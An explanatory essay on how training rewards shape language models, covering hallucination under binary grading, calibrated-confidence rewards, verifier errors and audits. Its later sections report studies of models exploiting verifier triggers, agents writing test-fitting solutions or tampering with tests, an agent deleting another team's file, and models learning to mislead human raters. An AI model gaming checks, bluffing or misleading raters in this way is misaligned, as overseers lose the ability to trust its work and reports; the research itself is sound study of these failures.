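A question that a model may not be able to answer has the same structure as the drug case. *Abstention*, such as saying "I don't know", corresponds to drug B because it is safe but certain not to be the best possible answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer gets no points. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

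"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a grader as binary if it gives only 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. The model knows how the grading works but not which answer is correct. Whatever it believes about the correct answer, abstaining is never its best option, because an abstention is certain to earn 0 and at least one answer has some chance of earning 1. If the question asks for someone's birthday, even a date picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

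Models will often be in this position, since many facts follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that after its initial training, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts is roughly at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Web search helps only when it finds the answer; otherwise, the grading still favours a guess.

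They mainly criticize benchmarks, the public tests that developers compete on. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer with some fabrication in it. The argument applies even more directly to a binary reward in training, because the reward changes the model itself.

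One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p - c(1 - p)$ on average, which is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, the trainer sets this fraction equal to $t$, which gives $c = t/(1 - t)$.

| Confidence needed, $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer |
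|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 93.3% (14/15) | 14 |

The last row is Jill's case. Compared with drug B, a lucky guess gains 10 and an unlucky one loses 140.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The same model could then do best at every threshold by abstaining more when the threshold is higher. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often will do better on some tests and one that rarely abstains will do better on others, and developers will argue over which penalty is fair. A fixed penalty is the same for a wrong birthday as for a wrong dose of medicine, and they concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake would do, which depends on the application and the user.

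### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

With a threshold, the policy must still either answer or abstain. Damani and colleagues instead train a model to give both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ now stands for correctness, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which is widely used to judge forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

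For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last term disappears when $q = p$, so the model does best to state its actual chance of being right. That leaves $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. The model learns to report how strong its evidence was, even though the check shows only whether the answer was right.

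A *proper scoring rule* is one under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score alone gives full marks to a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence, which is why the reward also includes a term for correctness. That term isn't enough with the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalty. The expected reward would then be $p + p \ln p + (1 - p)\ln(1 - p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. On such questions, an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would do better because it earns exactly 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded rules avoid the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

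They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two thirds of the questions to make the evidence incomplete. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

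| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. The comparison is a little unfair to the binary reward, since the model trained with it had never practised stating its confidence. But lack of practice doesn't explain why that model was worse calibrated than the untrained model on the other datasets. Asking the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before answering lowered its calibration error on the training task only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

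The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

### Paying for abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and varied the reward for abstaining. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earned $a$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when $2p - 1 > a$, or when $p > (1 + a)/2$.

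| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The questions had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. At −0.5, a model therefore has no reason to abstain, and neither model abstained.

Qwen's behaviour at 0.3 also roughly matches the derivation's prediction. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% of questions to 10.3%, and its right answers from 67.5% to 48%. So it would previously have correctly answered roughly half of the questions it now declined, which is below the 65% accuracy that makes answering worthwhile.

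Granite declined too often. When declining earned a reward of 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. When declining earned 0.3, it declined every question, even though answering that same fifth would have earned an average of about 0.43 each. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this could be noise, but larger experiments have produced similar collapses.

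On open-ended mathematics problems Granite failed in the opposite way: it never learned to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers even when the prompt offered the option, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention. The researchers then trained it first to imitate examples in which they had replaced 30% of the answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". After that it abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong, about half as many wrong as before any training. The model trained by reinforcement alone never abstained and got 66% right and 34% wrong, which was much better by the experiment's own scoring. Imitating random abstentions evidently hadn't taught Granite which problems to abstain on.

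*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the binary reward but changes what abstention earns. The reward is 1 unless a checking model finds a contradiction between the answer and documents from the web. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. On questions about obscure facts, training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 71.2% of questions to 26.8%, and the trained model abstained on 55.2%. When told to give its best guess, it was right about as often as before, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge.

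Expected reward can't fully explain this result. If abstaining always earns 1 and answering earns 1 only when right, a model that only maximized expected reward would abstain whenever it had any doubt. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limited how far training could push it in that direction, and the researchers also stopped training early if other skills declined. When they weakened the drift penalty, the model began writing very short answers with too little content to be wrong.

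Chen and colleagues also tried a graded reward, the share of an answer's claims that the documents supported. It reduced errors less than the binary reward did. The model learned to make claims that were true but vague or irrelevant, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, the score fell only to 53.9. A graded reward is better than a binary one only if the grades measure what makes the result valuable, and the share of true claims is a poor measure of how useful an answer is.

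### When the unchecked answer is the safe bet

In these experiments the safe option was honest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that make a false answer the safe option. They show a model a short Python function and ask whether it is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no test can confirm, because a function can pass tests and still have a bug.

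The reward is $b$ for "correct", with no check at all. It is $r$ for "buggy" with an input that does make the function fail, and 0 for "buggy" with one that doesn't. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that earns $b$ for certain. The honest answer earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. Honesty therefore has the higher expected reward when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

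One of their code models succeeded 73.5% of the time. If both answers received the same reward, the model would do better by bluffing. For honesty to do as well, $r$ would have to be at least 1.36 times $b$.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction with small models in seven set-ups, including two code models and several versions of a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and the researchers deliberately rewarded an unproved "yes". They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the items where bluffing was possible. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six of the set-ups, they also found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed. The code results are less precise, because the lowest ratio at which those models clearly stayed honest was 2.

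Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest. To find out why, the researchers built a control called a lottery. It rewards an honest answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not its evidence is good. At the start of training, the lottery and the real check have the same expected reward. On one version of the puzzle, with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs with the real check but recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the check stayed honest and two were undecided, while every lottery run collapsed.

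The real check rewards only attempts that work, so the model's attempts improve. In the four runs at 0.95, its success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised the ratio above 1 before bluffing crowded out the honest attempts. The initial expected rewards show which way training pushes at first, but as the policy improves under a real check, the answer with the highest expected reward can change.

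Functions that really are correct complicate matters. On those, "correct" is the right answer and the only one that earns anything, and learning to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy functions. The full condition for an update to increase honesty is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate on items where the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull from the correct functions. The pull fades once the model settles on the right answer for those functions. In code runs with a ratio of 1.25, honesty first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

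The spillover also works in the other direction, so rewarding the honest answer too heavily does harm. At a ratio of 2, both code models still recognized almost 80% of correct functions as correct. At a ratio of 3, they recognized only 45% and 52%, and called the rest buggy. A policy that maximized expected reward on each input separately would never call a correct function buggy, because no input makes a correct function fail, so that answer gets no reward however large $r$ is.

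Training with an option to abstain can collapse in the same way. The researchers trained a small model on school mathematics, where a right answer scored 1, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and an abstention 0. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged, so abstaining is like a sure reward of $\lambda$ and the ratio is $p(1 + \lambda)/\lambda$. The model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so a penalty of 9, which suits a 90% threshold, gives a ratio of 0.78. Both runs with that penalty ended with the model answering at most 3% of problems, when it should have kept answering those it was more than 90% likely to get right. A penalty that is well chosen for each question can still be too harsh for a model that is often wrong overall.

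Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for checked answers at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder version of the puzzle, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward, while the honesty of models trained on that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measurements come from a single run.

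### How often leading models guess

Leading models still guess often, though the rate can fall sharply from one model to the next. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this rate with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In September the firm reported that the rate at maximum effort had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

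Scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on this 3,000-question test and another 5% on avoiding wrong answers.

The rates can't show how much of the guessing comes from binary rewards, because the two models may differ in factual knowledge, training data and how OpenAI trained them, as well as in their rewards.

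A model may also guess despite internal signs that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured how much more strongly each model favoured starting an answer than starting an abstention, just before it wrote its first word. This difference separated the two kinds of question well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that favour answering acted early, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read the activity of these parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to abstain.

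## Whether a passed check is the fact itself

A verified reward would be fact-relative by definition if its check were never wrong. Real checks are sometimes wrong, and even a check that runs exactly as its programmer intended may test for something other than what the trainer wanted.

### The goal, the property and the verdict

The *goal* is what the trainer wants from an output, such as a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The *property* is what the check tests for, such as returning 0, 1 and 55 on three particular inputs. The *verdict* is the score the verifier gives. A program that only stores those three numbers has the property but doesn't meet the goal. A correct program that times out on a slow test machine meets the goal, yet its verdict is 0.

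| Check | Goal | Property | Where they can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | the right answer | a match with the stored answer | the stored answer is wrong, or the program doesn't see that 1/2 equals 0.5 |
| Unit tests | code that works | expected outputs on chosen inputs | the code fails on other inputs |
| Judging model | an answer that agrees with a reference | agreement, as the model sees it | the model approves an answer with no content |
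| Formal proof | a proof of the intended theorem | a formal statement follows from the axioms | the formal statement isn't the intended theorem |

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the training score the *proxy gap*. Verified rewards can still be hacked, although the paper remarks that people often assume they resist hacking because a program computes them. Using a program only makes testing for a property more reliable. The trainer chooses the property, and the program will test for a badly chosen one just as reliably.

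### How often each kind of check is wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. It distinguishes *false positives*, wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, from *false negatives*, correct outputs that it rejects. Which error is more common depends on what the check compares and who built it.

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually in a language, format or notation that the program didn't recognize. Acceptance also depends heavily on the program's settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted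 from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same equivalent rewritings. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. The answer key is sometimes wrong too. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by as much as 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software, an automated search found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Adding tests doesn't reliably fix this, because replacement tests written by language models rejected the correct repair 61.9% of the time.

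Measuring such errors takes another check, which may have errors of its own. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a longer set of tests rejected. Researchers examined these apparent false positives and found that only about half of the samples were actually incorrect.

Judging models are usually less accurate than rule-based programs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judging model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Judges can also respond to features unrelated to correctness. Single symbols and stock phrases that introduce reasoning raised the average false-positive rate of Llama-3-70B to 80.6% and that of GPT-4o to 14.6%. Both models are old, but Gupta and Joshi found that larger judges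 were not reliably safer. Polling several judges is of limited help because they make similar mistakes. By one estimate, nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Formal proof comes closest to certainty. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but the kernel can't check whether that statement matches the problem its writer had in mind. Suppose a translator formalizing a claim about prime numbers mistakenly adds the condition that they are divisible by 6. No prime is, so the formal statement holds trivially and a very short proof will pass. An audit of five benchmarks of formal mathematics made 4,833 findings, 398 of them proven mechanically. The findings included empty statements like this one and statements that no proof could establish.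 In a system that translated a model's answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. The remaining uncertainty lies mostly in the translation, which somebody has to read and judge.

Almost all these rates come from fixed collections of outputs, but outputs change during training as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. Better models presumably make more plausible mistakes. An error rate measured only before training may therefore be wrong by the end.

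### What a pass is worth

Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the probability that an accepted answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1 - \text{FN})}{p(1 - \text{FN}) + (1 - p)\,\text{FP}}$$

On MATH-500, the judging model accepts wrong answers at a rate of 0.336 and rejects right ones at a rate of 0.162. If the policy gets half the problems right, 71% of the accepted answers are right. If it gets only a fifth right, 38% are. The verifier's acceptance is therefore much weaker evidence of a right answer on hard problems, where the trainer most needs that evidence.

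For training, what counts is how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one. A right answer earns $1 - \text{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

With a perfect check $J$ is 1. For the judging model it is $0.838 - 0.336$, or about 0.50, and for the rule-based program it is about 0.90. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes whatever right and wrong answers earn in common and leaves a signal proportional to $J$. If half the answers are right, a perfect check puts right answers 0.5 above the average and wrong ones 0.5 below. The judging model puts them only 0.25 above and below. (Dividing by the standard deviation then changes the size of the update again.)

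These formulas treat errors as random: the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, whatever it looks like, and equally likely to reject any right one. In that case, if $Q(x, y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ to question $x$ is right, its average reward is

$$\text{FP} + J \cdot Q(x, y)$$

As long as $J$ is positive, the average reward still ranks answers by how likely they are to be right, even though individual verdicts are often false. A check with random errors therefore trains towards the same policy as a perfect check, but with a weaker signal. At $J = 0$ the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 training pushes towards wrong answers.

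### How much random error training tolerates

Some experiments fit this prediction well. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so $J$ was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

Reward errors did more harm with other models and set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In a study that held the length of training fixed and penalized drift from the starting model, random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from the training set-up, since restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points. False positives also do more damage than false negatives at the same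 $J$. In code experiments with $J$ at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

A wrong answer in an answer key earns a reward every time its question comes up, so errors in the key are not random in the required sense. When researchers replaced 10% of the key's answers with the model's own mistakes, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. Replacing every answer lowered it by 9.8 points, which is still a surprisingly small loss.

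The reward may also not have caused all of the learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, so it had probably seen those problems before. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. But 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the evidence that training tolerates noise comes largely from one model family.

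### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A verifier may also have a much higher false-positive rate for some kinds of wrong answer than for others. A wrong answer of a kind it often accepts can have a higher average reward than honest work. If the policy sometimes produces that kind of answer, training will reinforce it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a verifier's errors affect training. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the true answer. They planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier and used it to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four answers to each question. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums.

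| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
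| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected the common format, the models stopped using it. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

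The false positives "Certainly" and "python" both received full marks but had very different effects. The models adopted the whole way of answering that usually accompanied the word, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. An answer that opened with "Certainly!" went on to a normal worked solution, so the models' arithmetic improved as the word spread. Soon nearly every output contained it and passed. All four answers to a question then received a reward of 1, which left no training signal, so accuracy stopped rising.

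With "python", the models wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. In one example the result was about −33.05, when the right answer was 79.637. Such an answer always received a reward of 1, while ordinary arithmetic received 1 only when it was right, so training replaced arithmetic with imitation code.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take the outputs that contain the trigger, score them with the true verifier, and average their advantages. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They then used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one in each training run. "To the result" was common in the model's sums and had a positive value, and accuracy plateaued at 68%. "Reason step by" was equally common but had a negative value, and the model ended up repeating its instructions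 over and over, with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" also had a negative value but was rarer, and the model improved to 89% accuracy without adopting it.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer gives fewer false positives at first than accepting them on both sides, but it did more damage, apparently because it taught the models to give answers that were too high or too low. The harm also depended on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it.

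Making the "python" error less reliable also helped. When the verifier accepted outputs with the word only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they learned almost normally. This roughly fits the expected rewards. By the end of clean training, Qwen got 86% of its sums right, so doing the sums would earn more than a trigger that worked 80% of the time but less than one that always worked. Expected rewards don't explain everything, since Qwen got only a fifth of its sums right at the start and would have earned more from the 50% trigger too.

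These were planted errors on an easy task, but Gupta and Joshi report similar collapses with real judging models. With one judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Faults in real unit tests have sometimes been harmless. Training on MBPP's weak tests raised the measured reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on other problems. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps, evidently because the policy had found no general way to produce them.

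### Agents that game their tests

An *agent*, a model that uses tools to work through a task, may have more ways to pass a check without doing the work. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), current agents sometimes write solutions that fit only the tests, or tamper with the tests, even when instructed not to. Tampering undermines the check more than an ordinary false positive does, because the verdict then comes from a test the agent has changed.

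How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

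The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts some conduct that has little to do with fooling a scorer. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The tests cover finished models, so they can't show how much of the cheating came from faulty checks in training. The low scores do show that a highly capable agent doesn't have to cheat often.

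An agent's instructions can greatly affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Those instructions come close to telling the agent that passing the tests is the goal. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

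### Flattery, repair and audits

People who favour verified rewards can accept all of this and still have a good reply. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presented verified rewards as effectively free of reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. A confident tone won't make a broken program run. Anyone who finds a fault in a test can also correct it once and rerun the test on every earlier answer.

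The point about flattery holds for programs but not for judging models, which can approve a stock phrase. Even for programs it is only part of the answer, because an output can pass a check without doing what the task required. In a benchmark of inductive logic, models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their output gave the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule, which was enough to pass.

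The case for repair is stronger. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. Simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. However, models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a repair that works on easy tasks may not be enough for difficult ones. Repair can also be efficient, since fixing the 18 worst sets of tests in the MBPP study removed about half of the false positives.

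Judging models are harder to repair. In one experiment, researchers trained a judge to reject the meaningless outputs that had fooled it. This prevented the collapses they had seen before and cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. But a new search found other outputs that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

A trainer also has to find out that a check needs repair, and can't tell this from the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They compare two cases with the same verifier and the same policy. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policy goes through the same updates and the records are the same. A monitor that uses only the record therefore can't tell the two cases apart, and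 an automatic correction based on the record can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without the risk of suppressing right ones.

The record includes the answers themselves, so a person who knows the subject could often spot the bad ones. But that person would be using knowledge about correctness that the verifier didn't supply. Moya and colleagues call such extra information an *audit* and prove that some source of it is necessary.

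One experiment shows how much auditing accepted answers can help. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The researchers first trained the model to imitate a set of answers in which 30% were right, 30% were copied from the hint and 40% would fail the check, so about half of the answers the verifier accepted at that stage were presumably right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers instead audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the errors, 95.2% were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%.

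The audits in this experiment were never mistaken, but most trainers can't count on that. Egashira and colleagues found that occasional use of a perfect verifier was enough for mild faults but not for severe ones. Using it at every tenth step largely removed the plateau from "Certainly". With "python", the models still collapsed unless the perfect verifier scored every second step. Even then, they mostly kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

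For agents, the auditor may be another model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching agents that gamed programming tests. A judging model was highly effective in clear cases, while extra tests that the agent hadn't seen added very little. A judge can therefore be a poor source of rewards and still be useful for audits, since an audit can look for signs of cheating that no test covers. A judge will still miss some cheating, and UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This measures how willing an agent is to cheat, but it can't reveal loopholes that nobody planted.

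### How far the label still fits

Whether a program returns 55 for a certain input doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a working test gives a fully fact-relative verdict on that narrow question. The same verdict is only evidence of whether the program meets the goal, and the trainer chose that evidence before seeing the answer.

A passed check may even conflict with the rest of the evidence. Anyone who reads the source code of a program that stores three Fibonacci numbers has decisive reason to believe that it doesn't compute the others. The program still passes because the tests don't take the source code into account. It should fail by both the fact-relative and evidence-relative standards, so a verified reward can miss both at once.

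How well the term "fact-relative" fits depends on the check. For the sum of the primes below 20, it fits almost perfectly, because a match with 77 is the goal. For a formal proof, it fits once someone has confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For unit tests, it fits to the extent that the tests cover how people will use the program, and it can fit less well as the policy learns to exploit gaps in the tests during training. It fits worst when a model is the judge, because the model may approve an empty reply even when given a correct reference answer, like the adult who missed the meaning of the warning label. Such a verdict is closer to belief-relative, even when the reward based on it is called "verified".

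## What raters' approval measures

A rating is belief-relative, so a rater can err by misjudging the evidence she has. She can also judge that evidence correctly and still approve a false answer.

### Two ways to approve a wrong answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how well people recognize a well-argued false answer. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared two replies to each, one that corrected the mistake and explained it, and one that convincingly agreed with it. Five crowd-workers compared each pair without access to the web. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. A worker who knew nothing about the topic and picked the false reply after reading two plausible explanations may have weighed her evidence sensibly, even though her rating was factually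 wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave their raters much better evidence. They asked 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about a passage the raters could read. Each question had only two options, and a correct judgement earned $3 instead of $1.50. Even before the model was trained on approval, the raters were wrong about 40% of the time.

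The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read, but the raters had three minutes. Many of their ratings weren't evidence-relative if a rater's evidence includes everything on her screen, but they may have been if it includes only what she could take in. Littlejohn's doctor had the same problem, since her evidence determined which drug was the cure but she might not have been able to do the calculation.

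The two kinds of mistake need different remedies. More time would have helped the people reading passages, but the crowd-workers needed a source to check.

### When the policy writes the rater's evidence

Much of a rater's evidence about an answer is the answer itself, including its reasoning, sources and tone. The policy generates all of this, and training changes how it writes according to what raters have approved. In the three-drug case, by contrast, Jill's evidence doesn't depend on how she chooses. If doctors keep picking whatever looks like the cure, the lethal drug won't start to look more like it.

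To see what follows, let $v$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $o$ be everything the rater sees. Suppose that she rates each answer by its probability of being right, given what she sees and given how the current policy $\pi$ behaves:

$$a(o) = E_\pi[v \mid o]$$

Such a rater is *calibrated* for $\pi$. Of the answers she rates at 0.8, 80% are right. By the law of iterated expectations, her average rating is then

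$$E_\pi[a(o)] = E_\pi\big[E_\pi[v \mid o]\big] = E_\pi[v]$$

So average approval equals the share of answers that are right, however little the rater sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for tasks with many steps. They note that it can hold even for a rater who sees nothing, if she works out how well the policy does on average. They also call the assumptions unrealistic, because the rater has to know exactly which policy she is judging and reason about it perfectly.

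A rater who is calibrated for an earlier policy has no such guarantee. Suppose the earlier policy answered half the questions confidently and the other half hesitantly. Its confident answers were right 90% of the time and its hesitant ones 30%. The later policy gives the same answers but states all of them confidently.

| Policy | Confident answers | Hesitant answers | Share right | Average approval by the earlier standard |
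|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | half, 90% right | half, 30% right | 60% | 0.6 |
| Later | all, 60% right | none | 60% | 0.9 |

Approval has risen by half, and the policy is no more accurate than before.

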